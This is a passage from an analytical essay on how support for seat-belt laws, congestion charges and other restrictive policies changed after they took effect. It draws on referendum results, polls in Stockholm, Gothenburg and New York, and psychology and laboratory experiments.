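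By rough arithmetic, switching reduced the law's comfortable majority to a thin one but would not have defeated it alone. Of every 100 voters, 61 supported the law in the summer, and losing 15% of them leaves about 52. If the other 39 were all opponents and 4% of them switched to supporting it, the law gains one or two votes and ends with about 53%. Counting some of the 39 as undecided would raise the figure a little, since a few of the undecided presumably voted to keep the law. The remaining six or seven points of the decline must have another source, most likely people the summer survey never reached, such as the households that refused. Sampling error could account for about three points either way.

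This calculation treats the 15% as a share of the supporters who voted. If it is a share of all supporters, including those who did not vote, switching explains more of the defeat and the missing respondents explain less.

The poll was a poor forecast because some of the 61% support was weak and the sample included too few opponents. People who dislike a government rule may well also dislike a stranger's questions about it, in which case polls would tend to overstate support for rules that people see as intrusive. One survey in one state is thin evidence for a general rule, but it gives a sense of scale. With the same gap between poll and vote, the Massachusetts law would have needed about 65% in the summer poll to survive in November. New York's law, which had 71% support in its first September, would probably have survived a similar vote.

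It is harder to say why supporters held their views less firmly than opponents did. Opponents saw the law as an infringement of personal liberty and doubted that it reduced injuries, and a September study of casualties could not change the first of those beliefs. Supporters who thought belts were sensible could be persuaded by Williams, who told listeners daily that sensible people didn't need a law. The referendum may also have mattered, because from mid-January everyone in Massachusetts had reason to think the law might be repealed and so had less reason to rationalise it.

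Nobody appears to have run a comparable survey before the law took effect, so it is unclear whether support rose or fell to 61% during those first months. Majority support in the polls did little to protect the law once organised opponents could put it to a vote, even though it was in force and apparently working.

### The second Massachusetts referendum

Massachusetts went without a belt law for seven years. By November 1993, about 32% of its residents wore belts, against a national average of 62%, and 45 states had belt laws. The legislature passed a new belt law in January 1994 and overrode the governor's veto on 1 February. The fine was now $25, and police could still issue it only after stopping the driver for something else.

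Robert Ford, a sign painter who had campaigned against the first law, got the new one onto the ballot that November. Williams did not resume his earlier role. This time voters kept the law by 1,240,271 to 844,755, or 59.5% of those who voted on the question, according to Massachusetts's official results.

The two referendums are unusually comparable because they involved the same electorate and nearly the same law, and each took place less than a year after the law took effect. Support was 13 points higher in the second vote. Living under the law can't be the main reason, because no law was in force for most of the time between the votes. Other changes had moved opinion. Belt laws had become normal in nearly all the other states, belt use had quadrupled nationally since 1984, and air bags had reached ordinary cars. Williams's absence presumably helped too. If Massachusetts had kept its first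 law, surveys in 1986 and 1994 might have shown a similar rise, and people would have credited the law with it.

### Michigan and Nebraska

Michigan's law took effect on 1 July 1985. Roos recounts that David Hollister, the state representative who introduced it, received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. As in New York, belt use rose sharply and then fell partway back. *Effects Of Mandating Seatbelt Use* reports roadside surveys that found 19.8% belt use before the law passed, 58.4% just after it took effect and 43.0% that December. Michigan kept the law, so a steep early drop in compliance did not mean that a law was about to be repealed.

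In Nebraska, belt use rose from 23% in 1984 to 45% in 1985, then fell to 40% in 1986, according to figures that a supporter of a new belt law gave in a 1992 debate in the Nebraska Legislature. That decline was smaller than Michigan's or New York's, but of the three states, only Nebraska repealed its law. Nebraskans voted for repeal on the same day as the Massachusetts vote, by a margin of 1,183 (268,127 to 266,944), according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Referendum 401, Mandatory Seat Belts Referendum (1986)*.

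The result was so close that even a small influence could have decided it. A consultant for the law's supporters blamed a general mood of voting "no", and told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) that a school consolidation law on the same ballot had lost by a wide margin. This explanation is plausible, though the losing side had an interest in offering it. A referendum on a new law also reflects how voters feel about the government that passed it, which a poll on the law alone won't measure.

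The difference between Michigan and Nebraska probably depended less on how people felt about seat belts than on whether anyone forced a vote in the first two years. By November 1986, 26 states had passed belt laws and voters had repealed two of them, according to Time. Governments themselves withdrew some other laws, such as Canada's consumer carbon charge.

Nebraska's belt use had dropped to 32% by 1992, lower than under the law but still above the 23% of 1984. Another speaker in the Legislature that year said polls now showed the public would accept a belt law, and the state has one today.

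### Belt use and support since then

As laws spread, observed belt use in the United States rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 and 75% in 2002. In 2025 it reached 91.3% among adults in the front seats, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. By 2020 New Hampshire was the only state without a belt law for adults.

Belt use is an imperfect guide to support for the laws. In New York, belt use and support moved in opposite directions during 1985, and in a study that carmakers commissioned that year, 86% of Americans said belts saved lives while 41% wore them. People can buckle up out of habit and dislike the fine. The best signs of support are political. In Massachusetts, where opposition had been best organised, no popular vote since 1986 has gone against a belt law, and the only later attempt at repeal lost by a wide margin.

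Support for the existing law did not lead to support for a tougher one. In January 2006 the Massachusetts House voted 76 to 74 to let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt, but in May it rejected the bill 80 to 76 (Claims Journal, *Mass. House Goes in Reverse, Nixes Primary Seat Belt Law*, 2006). In 2016 police still needed another reason to stop a driver, and only New Hampshire and South Dakota had lower belt use, according to Insurance Journal. The opponents it described still objected to government intrusion into what they saw as a personal decision, the same argument made against the law in 1986.

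## Congestion charges in Stockholm, Gothenburg, London and New York

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into a crowded part of a city at busy times, meant to get some people to travel in other ways so that the remaining traffic moves faster. Shortly before Stockholm introduced one in 2006, two in three people with an opinion opposed it, but after living with it for seven months, the city's voters chose to keep it. Massachusetts voters, by contrast, repealed their first seat-belt law ten months after it took effect.

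### The Stockholm trial

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor publicly promised that the city would have no road tolls in the next term. The Social Democrats won but needed the small Green party's support to govern nationally, so they agreed to its demand for a full-scale trial of congestion charging in Stockholm. According to Eliasson, opponents raised the broken promise more often than any other argument. Among newspaper articles on the subject, 39% were negative and 3% were positive.

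The opposition proposed a referendum, which it expected to win. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed it, because people could vote for the party and against the charge on the same day. The vote took place in September 2006, after the trial and alongside the general election. Holding it after the trial probably saved the charge, which would have lost heavily in 2005.

From January 2006, drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a ring around Stockholm's inner city on a weekday between 6.30 am and 6.30 pm, up to €6 a day (Börjesson, 2018, *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*). Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. In the referendum, 53% of valid votes were for keeping the charge.

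Only the vote in the city of Stockholm counted. Some surrounding municipalities also held referendums, and adding up all the votes gives a majority against the charge. That total is no more representative than the city's vote, because the surrounding municipalities that held referendums all had liberal or conservative majorities and polls showing that residents opposed the charge. City residents weren't simply voting to tax suburban commuters, since about two-thirds of them lived inside the ring, where people paid much more on average than those outside. People inside the ring also saved less time, because the worst queues ran into the city in the morning and out of it in the afternoon.

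In six surveys between 2004 and 2011, people said how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. In the table, support means an answer of "certainly yes" or "probably yes".

| Survey | Area sampled | Support, excluding "don't know" | Support, all respondents | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | County | 43% | 38% | 11% |
| 2005, just before the trial | County | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| April 2006, during the trial | County | 53% | 48% | 8% |
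| December 2007 | City | 65% | 52% | 19% |
| 2010 | City | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| 2011 | Urban core of the county | 68% | 57% | 15% |

Changes in the area surveyed matter less than how "don't know" answers are treated. Among all respondents, support barely moved between April 2006 and 2010, and the percentage in the third column rose mainly because opponents had become undecided. The share answering "certainly no" fell from 46% in 2005 to 14% in 2011, a larger change than the rise in "certainly yes" from 16% to 28%. Many Stockholmers seem to have stopped objecting to the charge without becoming enthusiastic about it.

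Between April 2006 and December 2007, support among people with an opinion rose by 12 points, even though the city had switched the charge off for most of that time. During those months, the referendum also gave the charge the mandate that critics had said it lacked. The liberal and conservative parties won the election, kept their promise to respect the result and earmarked the revenue for the road bypass. Eliasson reads the earmarking as a signal to motorists that driving was acceptable. By then no large party was urging its voters to oppose the charge.

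Rationalisation would also predict a rise at that point, because the charge had changed from a temporary trial to a permanent policy. Eliasson cites research by Schade and Baum, who found that people view road pricing more favourably when they believe it is inevitable.

### What changed minds in Stockholm

Eliasson tested the learning explanation with a survey question about whether the charge would reduce, or had reduced, queues on roads into and within the city. He sorted the answers into large benefits, some benefits and none. In every survey, people who saw large benefits were far more likely to support the charge.

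But the share of people who saw benefits changed much less than support did. Just before the trial, 19% expected large benefits and 22% expected none. During the trial, 31% saw large benefits and 17% saw none. By 2011 support had doubled, but 22% saw large benefits and 24% saw none, close to the shares before the trial.

By a rough calculation, these beliefs can explain little of the rise in support. At its lowest point, support was 63% among people who saw large benefits and 35% among those who saw some, and it must have been very low among those who saw none. If each group had kept that level of support, the shift in beliefs during the trial would have raised total support by about five points, but it actually rose by 19. With the 2011 beliefs, total support would still have been the same as in 2005. Eliasson reached the same conclusion with a fuller calculation that used twelve groups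 and accounted for how much people paid. Support rose within every group, reaching 90% among people who saw large benefits and 77% among those who saw some, and more than tripling among those who saw none.

This doesn't fully rule out learning. The 2011 survey asked a different question, about what would happen to congestion if the city abolished the charge. People also forget past traffic conditions. Each year 20% to 25% of Stockholm's workforce change jobs or start work, and 15% to 20% of residents move house, so after five years few people could compare the same journey before and after the charge. Someone could have come to support the charge because of shorter queues in 2006, then forgotten the queues but kept the opinion. The five points in the calculation may therefore be a real effect that outlasted the belief behind it.

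The question also covered only congestion, and people could have learned that the charge was less trouble than they had feared. Drivers adapted without much noticing: their own accounts implied 5% to 10% fewer car trips across the ring, but private trips actually fell by about 30%. Eliasson accepts that discovering that life went on as usual may have softened some opposition, especially among the drivers most affected. He doubts that it could have produced such a large rise in support in every group, including people who had little to fear.

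The table shows support by how often people paid the charge, excluding "don't know" answers.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car in the household | 68% | 62% | 77% | 83% |
| Car, but never pays | 47% | 32% | 53% | 69% |
| Pays sometimes | 29% | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| Pays often | 21% | 15% | 30% | 53% |

Support among people who paid often rose from 15% to 53%, probably partly because the group's membership changed. Before the trial, surveyors classed people by what they would have paid if they had kept driving as usual. Afterwards they classed them by what they had paid or how often they crossed the ring. A driver who hated the charge and switched to the train would have counted as a frequent payer in 2005 but not in 2011. Some of the frequent payers of 2011 may have paid nothing themselves, because employers can pay the charge for company cars, which according to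 Börjesson make up 37% of the passenger cars crossing the ring.

Regrouping can't explain the whole pattern, though, because support also rose by 21 points among people without a car. Few of them can have been frequent drivers who gave up their cars because of the charge.

Before the trial, support dropped 15 points between 2004 and 2005 among car owners who never expected to pay, but only six points among those who expected to pay often. Loss aversion would have produced the opposite pattern, since the frequent payers had the most to lose. Eliasson suggests that the campaign put off the unaffected car owners. Supporters of the charge had talked as if all driving were bad, and opponents had made the charge a question of fairness and broken promises.

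Eliasson builds his preferred explanation on this, and on the idea that people without a settled view borrow one from a similar subject. During the fight over the trial, both sides argued in moral terms and opinions hardened. After the referendum, the charge became a technical matter, like a speed limit or a bus fare, and people judged it more calmly. This account fits the fall in support among people who didn't expect to pay and the rise in support while the charge was switched off. The learning explanation accounts for neither. But Eliasson's account could also fit many other patterns, and he calls part of his discussion speculative.

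The share of positive newspaper articles rose from 3% to 42% during the Stockholm trial. Eliasson reports that the negative share fell from 39% to 22%, but *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, the study that analysed the coverage, describes no dramatic change in the negative share and a shift from neutral to positive articles. Coverage and public opinion changed at the same time, so the figures don't show which influenced the other. Dutch smokers' views of the bar ban, by comparison, hardly responded to what they read.

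### Gothenburg

Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, has about half a million people. Its charge took effect in January 2013 and worked much like Stockholm's, but the city wanted it for a different reason. Politicians had seen Stockholm use its revenue to win national money for transport, and they negotiated a €3.4 billion package of their own, to be paid for partly by the charge. The largest project was the West Link, a €2 billion rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost. The city paid only 4% of the package.

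Gothenburg also had less congestion for the charge to reduce, and it was limited to a few motorway junctions. Only 26% of commuters on the affected routes used public transport, compared with 77% in Stockholm (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2015, *The Gothenburg congestion charge*). Most residents lost out financially, even after counting the time they saved.

Researchers sent questionnaires to random samples of residents in November 2012, two months before the charge began, and again in November 2013. They received 1,582 and 1,426 replies, a response rate of about 40%. Respondents said how they would vote in a referendum on the charge and the infrastructure package together. Excluding the undecided, support rose from 33% to 50%. The two samples were independent, so the survey can't show which individuals changed their minds.

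The questionnaire also asked people to rate statements about the environment, taxes, inequality and the use of prices to ration scarce things, from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). Average answers hardly changed. Agreement that taxes in Sweden were too high fell from 4.5 to 4.2, and agreement that congestion was one of the city's worst problems fell from 5.0 to 4.9. In *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (2017), the journal version of their comparison of four cities, Hess and Börjesson modelled how these attitudes and the amount people paid affected their vote. They attribute the rise in support mainly to acceptance of the status quo, rather than to changes in the attitudes, in their influence on the vote, or in people's self-interest.

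Using the same survey, Börjesson and colleagues had traced most of the rise to status quo bias. They found that some other causes also contributed, but that larger benefits than expected did not. That last result is less surprising in Gothenburg than elsewhere, because few drivers there faced long queues. The finding is still strong evidence that support can rise without people discovering unexpected benefits.

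The evidence for status quo bias is more indirect. Hess and Börjesson infer it because the other explanations failed, so what they attribute to it could include the effects of factors the questionnaire left out, such as relief that the payment system worked or weariness with the debate.

Two studies followed the same people over time. One is *The road to acceptance* (2016), in which 4,738 people answered a survey twice before the charge took effect and once after, and were more positive after. According to van Wee and colleagues, the participants found the system easier to use than they had expected and its effects less negative. This doesn't contradict Börjesson and colleagues, because the participants learned about the charge's drawbacks, not its benefits.

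The panel of car owners described earlier also helps address the problem of regrouping in Stockholm. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes improved both among people who switched to other transport or commuted less and among those who kept driving and paid the charge. Because the researchers surveyed the same people each time, opponents moving from one group to another can't explain the change.

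The charge still lost a referendum in Gothenburg. A local tabloid organised a petition for the vote, and 90,000 residents signed. In September 2014, 20 months after the charge took effect, voters answered the question "Do you think that the congestion tax should continue after the 2014 election?" Börjesson and Kristoffersson report that 57% said no, while later papers by the same researchers give 55%. A majority in the city centre wanted to keep the charge, but only 39% did elsewhere in the city. The referendum was advisory, and the city council kept the charge because the revenue was already committed.

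A poll taken in Gothenburg just after the referendum found majority support, at 51% to 57% depending on the paper, which is between 6 and 14 points above the vote. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* suggests that the 22% who were undecided in the poll may have leaned towards "no", or that people who liked the charge were more willing to answer. The gap resembles the one between poll and vote in Massachusetts in 1986.

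Börjesson and Kristoffersson offer a third possibility, that some people who accepted the charge voted against the rail tunnel. The poll asked about the two separately, but the referendum allowed only one answer for both. Support for the tunnel was falling in the months before the vote. The wording may also have mattered. The ballot called the charge a "tax", and Eliasson's argument implies that this word brings out hostile feelings.

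### Raising the charge

Support fell in both Swedish cities after the charge increased. In January 2016, Stockholm raised its peak price from €2 to €3.50 a crossing and began charging on the Essinge bypass, a congested motorway that it had left free in 2006 to make the scheme more acceptable. Support in the city, which had risen to more than 70% by 2013, was 60% in 2016, the first fall since the charge began.

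Support for charging on the bypass rose from 47% of city residents in 2013 to 53% after the charge there took effect, while support for the scheme as a whole fell. A hostile campaign does not explain that fall, because the media hardly covered the changes.

Börjesson lists several other possible explanations: the higher price, the extension, travel times that improved too little for anyone to notice, and the spending of the revenue on metro lines with estimated benefits of less than a third of their cost. The survey can't separate their effects. Loss aversion would predict a fall at this point, because people had got used to the old price and would feel the increase as a new loss, followed by a recovery once the new price became normal.

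In Gothenburg, support for the congestion charge rose from 27% just before it began to about half in 2014. The peak charge went up by 22% in January 2015, purely to raise money for the infrastructure package. Support then kept falling and had not recovered by 2018. The price rise may be only part of the cause, because the West Link was also losing support throughout. Gothenburg shows that a rise in support in the first year or two may not last.

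Börjesson advises cities to hold a trial before a referendum, and not to start with a simple scheme that they intend to tighten later, because each revision reopens the debate. Her advice is based on two cities, with one or two revisions in each, so it is a reasonable inference but not an established rule. Support in Stockholm, at 60%, was also still far above the 34% of 2005.

### London

London's charge took effect in 2003 under Mayor Ken Livingstone. According to Transport for London, the public body that runs the charge, support averaged 39% over three months before the start and 53.5% over four months after it. Van Wee and colleagues report these figures and the agency's explanations for the rise, which are that fewer people were affected than had expected to be, congestion fell more than expected, and people learned how to pay. Averages over several months depend less on any one poll,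 but they don't show whether support was still rising or had levelled off. The published comparison also doesn't cover later years, when support in Stockholm and Gothenburg changed most.

### New York

New York's toll took effect in January 2025 and charges most drivers $9 a day to use the streets of Midtown and lower Manhattan. Governor Kathy Hochul had planned a $15 toll, paused it in June 2024, and then brought it back at $9. Voters statewide approved of the pause by 45% to 23%, according to Siena Research Institute's *Hochul with a Big Lead in a Very Early Democratic Primary Look* (2025).

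Siena polled the whole state on the toll several times but changed the question twice. The August 2024 figures come from Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024), and the December and 2025 figures come from Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024, 2025). The last column leaves out people who were undecided or "in the middle".

| Siena poll | Choice offered | For the toll | Against | For, among those choosing a side |
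|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Start it now, or stop it for good | 22% | 59% | 27% |
| December 2024 | Support or oppose its return at $9 | 29% | 51% | 36% |
| March 2025 | Keep it, or eliminate it | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| May 2025 | Keep it, or eliminate it | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| June 2025 | Keep it, or eliminate it | 37% | 44% | 46% |

In December, interviewers asked only whether people supported or opposed the governor's plan. From March, they first read out two opinions. Governor Hochul said the toll was working, cutting traffic and raising money for public transport, and should remain. President Trump said it was "nothing more than an unfair tax on working commuters" and should end. Respondents could side with either or place themselves "in the middle".

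The new wording could have raised support because it mentioned that traffic had fallen, asked about removing the toll instead of introducing it, and invited people in a largely Democratic state to side with either their governor or a Republican president. *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025), from Streetsblog NYC, which favours the toll, concedes that the shift may partly reflect local opposition to the president. The rise from 29% to 33% or 39% therefore can't be attributed to living with the toll.

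The three polls with identical wording are a fairer test, and they show little change. Between March and June, the shares wanting to keep the toll and to end it each rose by four points, as fewer people were undecided. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the more favorable result in May could be due to chance.

Opinion moved further in the city than in the state. In December, 32% of city voters supported the toll and 56% opposed it. In March, 42% wanted to keep it and 35% wanted to end it, according to The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy*. Both wording changes apply here too, but the 31-point swing in net support is too large to attribute confidently to wording. In June, city voters still favoured keeping the toll.

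In the suburbs near the city, by contrast, opposition to the toll grew. Voters there wanted to end it by 48% to 30% in March, according to NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls, city voters approve* (2025), and by 58% to 29% in June. Neither poll covered New Jersey, where many of the drivers who pay the toll live. The Stockholm referendum had a similar gap, since the suburbs had no binding vote.

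Siena's pollster said in March 2025 that support from a third of voters was the best result congestion pricing had achieved in a Siena poll. But Siena had found 52% of New Yorkers in favour in January 2019, when the toll was still a proposal without a price, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019).

Two months after the toll began, Quinnipiac University asked voters whether they supported or opposed it, and found 41% in favour and 54% against. This was almost the same as its 2018 result of 42% in favour and 52% against, reported in Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018). Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025) compared the new poll with Siena's 29% in December and took it as a sign that the gap was narrowing. Quinnipiac's own earlier poll is a better baseline, because Siena is a different pollster and asked a different question.

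Together, the polls fit Goodwin's curve, but in its first six months the New York toll at best regained the support it had when it was only an idea. Stockholm's charge was more popular within four months than it had been as an idea.

Politics may explain part of the difference. The Biden administration approved the toll in November 2024. The Trump administration withdrew the approval in February 2025 and set a deadline of 21 March for the toll to end, according to Mass Transit's *NY* (2025). New York was still charging the toll when Siena polled in late June, but drivers had good reason to think it might soon end. That should have weakened both rationalisation and any sense that the toll was now normal.

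Party loyalty probably both raised and lowered support for New York's toll. Democrats wanted to keep it by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it gone. In Stockholm, the parties that had fought the charge adopted it after the referendum, so their voters no longer had a party reason to oppose it. Nothing similar happened in New York in the toll's first six months, but a fight with an unpopular president may have won the toll some supporters who cared little about traffic.

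### How much research there is

Van Wee and colleagues had hoped to do a systematic review of support for controversial transport policies before and after they took effect, but their search of the academic database Scopus found too few studies. All eight studies on road pricing found rising support, but they cover only six cities in three countries. Three of them concern the same Stockholm charge and two concern Gothenburg.

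Support sometimes rose without reaching a majority. A year after Oslo's toll ring opened, positive views had risen from 28% to 40%, but 55% were still negative. In a second study, which covered three Norwegian cities, the share of negative users fell from 50% to 34% in Bergen, from 72% to 48% in Trondheim and from 70% to 64% in Oslo. Norway's tolls mainly paid for roads, which may have made them easier for drivers to accept, although the similar plan in Gothenburg gained little support.

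The review's list of reasons for the increases in support should be read with caution. It lists larger benefits than expected for the Gothenburg study by Börjesson and colleagues, who had ruled out that explanation. Several other entries say that attitudes changed, and van Wee and colleagues admit that this comes close to explaining attitudes by attitudes. They also restrict their conclusions to policies that people generally judge, in hindsight, to have worked.

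None of the eight studies covers opinion after the price rises of 2015 and 2016, so they leave out the falls in support in Stockholm and Gothenburg. The review also includes no before-and-after survey of residents in Lyon. Hess and Börjesson mention that Lyon briefly had road pricing in 1997 and abolished it because of public opposition.

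## Experiments that change only whether a rule is already in force

Gothenburg's congestion charge came with a rail tunnel, a petition and hostile tabloid coverage, so surveys there can't isolate the effect of its start. Researchers can get closer with an experiment in which they describe the same rule to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that it is planned and the other that it already applies, and compare the answers.

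### Planned for next year or in force since last year

Granulo and colleagues ran six experiments of this kind with 4,629 people in Britain and Germany, and registered them all in advance. The policy either would start in a year or had started a year ago. Everyone then rated their anger at the government from 1 to 6. In the last three experiments, people also reported how frustrated they were with the government and how much they felt it restricted their freedom.

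The details below come from Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, a summary for animal advocates, and from *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (Reynolds, 2025).

| Policy | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat | 719, UK | Less anger once in force, with the smallest difference for meat |
| Compulsory vaccination | 244, UK | Less anger once in force |
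| Motorway speed limit | 809, Germany | Less anger once in force, but a smaller difference than for vaccination |
| Ban on commuting by car | 600, UK | Less resistance once in force, and less thought about personal losses |
| The same ban, with half the participants writing about their losses | 1,635, UK | Writing about losses increased resistance |
| The same ban, with half the participants reading about its benefits | 622, UK | Reading about benefits reduced resistance |

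Across the six experiments, resistance was 16% lower when the policy was already in force. If the average rating for a planned policy were 3.5, the middle of the scale, that drop would bring it to about 2.9. The difference is modest, and many participants who were angry about a planned policy would still have been angry about an existing one. In the vaccination and speed-limit experiments, anger was lower about existing policies whatever people thought of vaccines or speed limits in general.

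Granulo and colleagues also re-analysed surveys from 2005 and 2006 covering 49,674 people in 26 European countries. Respondents rated their opposition to smoking bans from 1 to 4. Between the two surveys, planned workplace bans took effect in Belgium, Scotland and Spain. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but did not fall significantly in Spain. The researchers suggest that Spain's ban was too partial to settle the debate. That explanation fits the trouble with the Dutch bar ban, but they offered it after seeing the result, and the pattern across the three countries is less consistent than in the experiments.

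### Thinking about losses and thinking about benefits

Granulo and colleagues think that people facing a change focus on what they will lose, and that once the change has happened they think less about those losses and more about social benefits, such as cleaner air. This differs slightly from loss aversion, which made a cost of 10 feel like 20 in the worked example of the city charge. Here, people may weigh the cost normally but think about it more before the change.

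The first experiment on the car ban supports this only indirectly. People who read about a planned ban thought more about their own losses, which statistically explained part of their greater anger. But angry people may also look for losses to justify their anger. The next two experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed what people were thinking about. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a seminar abstract on the research, reports that writing about personal losses raised resistance and kept it up for a ban already in force.

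In the final experiment, half the participants read that the ban was meant to improve health, cut emissions and make the public safer. They were less angry than those who read only about the ban. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, says in the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that people who learned of the benefits early were much less inclined to reject the measure before it took effect.

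Unlike voters, however, participants in these experiments did not hear both sides. A campaign that stresses benefits will usually meet opponents who remind people of their losses every day, as Jerry Williams did on Boston radio. Reynolds points out that the studies also did not account for trust in government, and people who distrust a government are unlikely to believe its list of benefits.

### Whether certainty is enough

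The experiments by Granulo and colleagues changed more than whether the rule was in force. A policy planned for next year could still fail, while one that has lasted a year has already survived opposition. People are also usually less angry about a policy that is no longer new.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization*, by the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons, shows that people can like a rule more simply because it is certain to take effect. Seventy-six students read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided on lower limits, which would definitely take effect. A third read that the limits would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. None of the students was living under the new limits. Compared with the group that read only the experts'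 view, students who read that the limits were certain liked them more, and students who read that they were likely liked them less.

The difference came almost entirely from frequent drivers. Among them, certainty raised approval by about as much as doubt lowered it. These estimates are rough because each group had about 25 students, but the study included a group with no restriction to react to or rationalise, which most opinion research lacks.

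In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. When the ban was certain, they said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. When the ban might fail, they said phone use mattered more, and a small chance of failure had about the same effect as a larger one. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, so people weren't simply inferring from the news that a ban must be sensible or controversial.

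So part of the 16% drop that Granulo and colleagues found may come from certainty about the law. If so, a government could expect some of the improvement as soon as a law was certain, before anyone had to obey it.

### The days around the start

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, asked whether the start date adds to support when people already know a change is coming. She surveyed people just before and after three real events. Little else can change in a few days, so the comparison comes close to an experiment, but with rules that people actually faced.

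The first event was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited 29 residents shortly before the ban and 50 in the week after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group found the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement on people's rights. This is a weak test because the study was very small and surveyed different people each time.

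In 2015 Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant and bar patios. Laurin asked 248 smokers how much of their smoking they did in such places, then later asked them again about the same past habits. Smokers asked again two days before the ban gave about the same figures as they had the first time, while those asked two days after it gave lower ones. Laurin concludes that the second group had adjusted their memories so that the law would seem less restrictive, although some may just have been reluctant to admit to a habit that was now illegal. Stockholm's drivers also gave up far more car trips than they reported. If people forget what a law made them give up, a survey that later asks how much it affected them will understate its burden.

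Her third study, the only one she preregistered, followed 621 Americans from December 2016 to the three days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as to become more negative. Views also improved among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and among those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration, which is hard to explain as a result of learning.

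However, reactions to a new president may not carry over to laws, because many people give a new president the benefit of the doubt for a while. Laurin argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that polls taken before a measure starts will overestimate the opposition that emerges afterward. Three studies covering days or weeks can't establish that for laws in general. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* mentions that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while the Supreme Court's ruling for same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift.

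### Voting on a toll before and after paying it

In *Learning to accept welfare-enhancing policies*, Janusch, Kroll and colleagues (2020) had 192 students play a traffic game for money in a laboratory at Colorado State University. The students received clear figures on what a rule had done for them, which people in Laurin's surveys and the studies of imagined policies did not.

The students played in groups of six, and each chose between two roads in every round. Road B always took 12 minutes. Road A took 5 minutes for a single driver and one minute longer for each extra driver, so it took 10 minutes if all six used it. A minute was worth 12, 11 and 10 tokens to three of the players and 4, 3 and 2 to the others. Since A was always faster, everyone had a reason to take it, but when all six did, the group lost 420 tokens' worth of time a round. If only the three players with the most valuable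 time took A, the loss would be 339. A toll of 21 tokens on A was enough to produce that split.

In half the groups, the researchers shared all the toll revenue equally among the six players, which left everyone better off. In the rest, they shared only 40% of it. For the player whose time was worth 4 tokens a minute, ten minutes on A cost 40 tokens without the toll. With the toll, the player's best choice was B, which cost 48. Each player's share was 10.5 tokens when all the revenue was returned, which lowered this player's cost to 37.5. When only 40% was returned, the share was 4.2 tokens and the cost was 43.8.

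Players voted three times on whether the last ten rounds should have the toll. They voted before playing, after ten rounds without it, and after ten more with it. A die roll determined which vote counted, and nobody saw any result until all three votes were in. Each of the bottom two rows averages the published figures for three types of player.

| Voted for the toll | Before playing | After rounds without the toll | After rounds with the toll |
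|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue returned | 49% | 58% | 80% |
| 40% returned | 58% | 65% | 50% |
| Players who gained, 40% returned | 63% | 65% | 79% |
| Players who lost, 40% returned | 54% | 65% | 21% |

The first votes bore no clear relation to what players stood to gain or lose, although players had the numbers to work this out. Their general outlook mattered more at that stage. In the second vote, players whose questionnaire answers about society favoured hierarchy were less likely to support the toll than egalitarians who also believed in collective responsibility. By the third vote, players' financial gains or losses predicted how they voted, and their outlook no longer did. In an earlier experiment that Janusch and colleagues describe, outlook still mattered after people had experienced a tax, but that tax affected everyone equally.

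Early experience with the toll was also misleading. In the groups that got 40% back, the toll achieved almost none of the possible saving in its first five rounds because players were still choosing the wrong roads, so a trial that ended then would have made it look useless.

These results favour the learning explanation, which fit the Swedish evidence poorly. This is probably because players were shown their exact costs with and without the toll, information that Stockholm residents never received. The game also lasted only about 75 minutes, too short for a toll to become part of normal life. Learning may therefore dominate when people can easily see how a rule affects them, while habit or rationalisation may dominate when they cannot.

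Janusch and colleagues built the game partly on economic models in which people resist a reform because they don't know whether they will win or lose from it. Suppose 40 of a city's 100 drivers know that a toll will gain them 2 a day. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 2 and 40 will lose 2, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of these 60 expects to lose about 0.67 a day, so they vote against the toll and it gets 40% of the vote. After a year with the toll, everyone knows whether they gain or lose, and 60% want to keep it. Support has grown even though nobody's tastes have changed and the toll works exactly as forecast. Support would fall instead if most people expected to gain and then found that they had lost.

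### Less anger and more support

Anger and support are related but distinct. The 76 students who judged the speed limit rated both their support and how annoyed they would be, and the two ratings had a correlation of −0.49. Annoyance accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in support. We can't tell from a 16% fall in anger how many votes would change, because someone can become less angry about a tax and still want it repealed. In Stockholm, many people moved from "certainly no" to "don't know".

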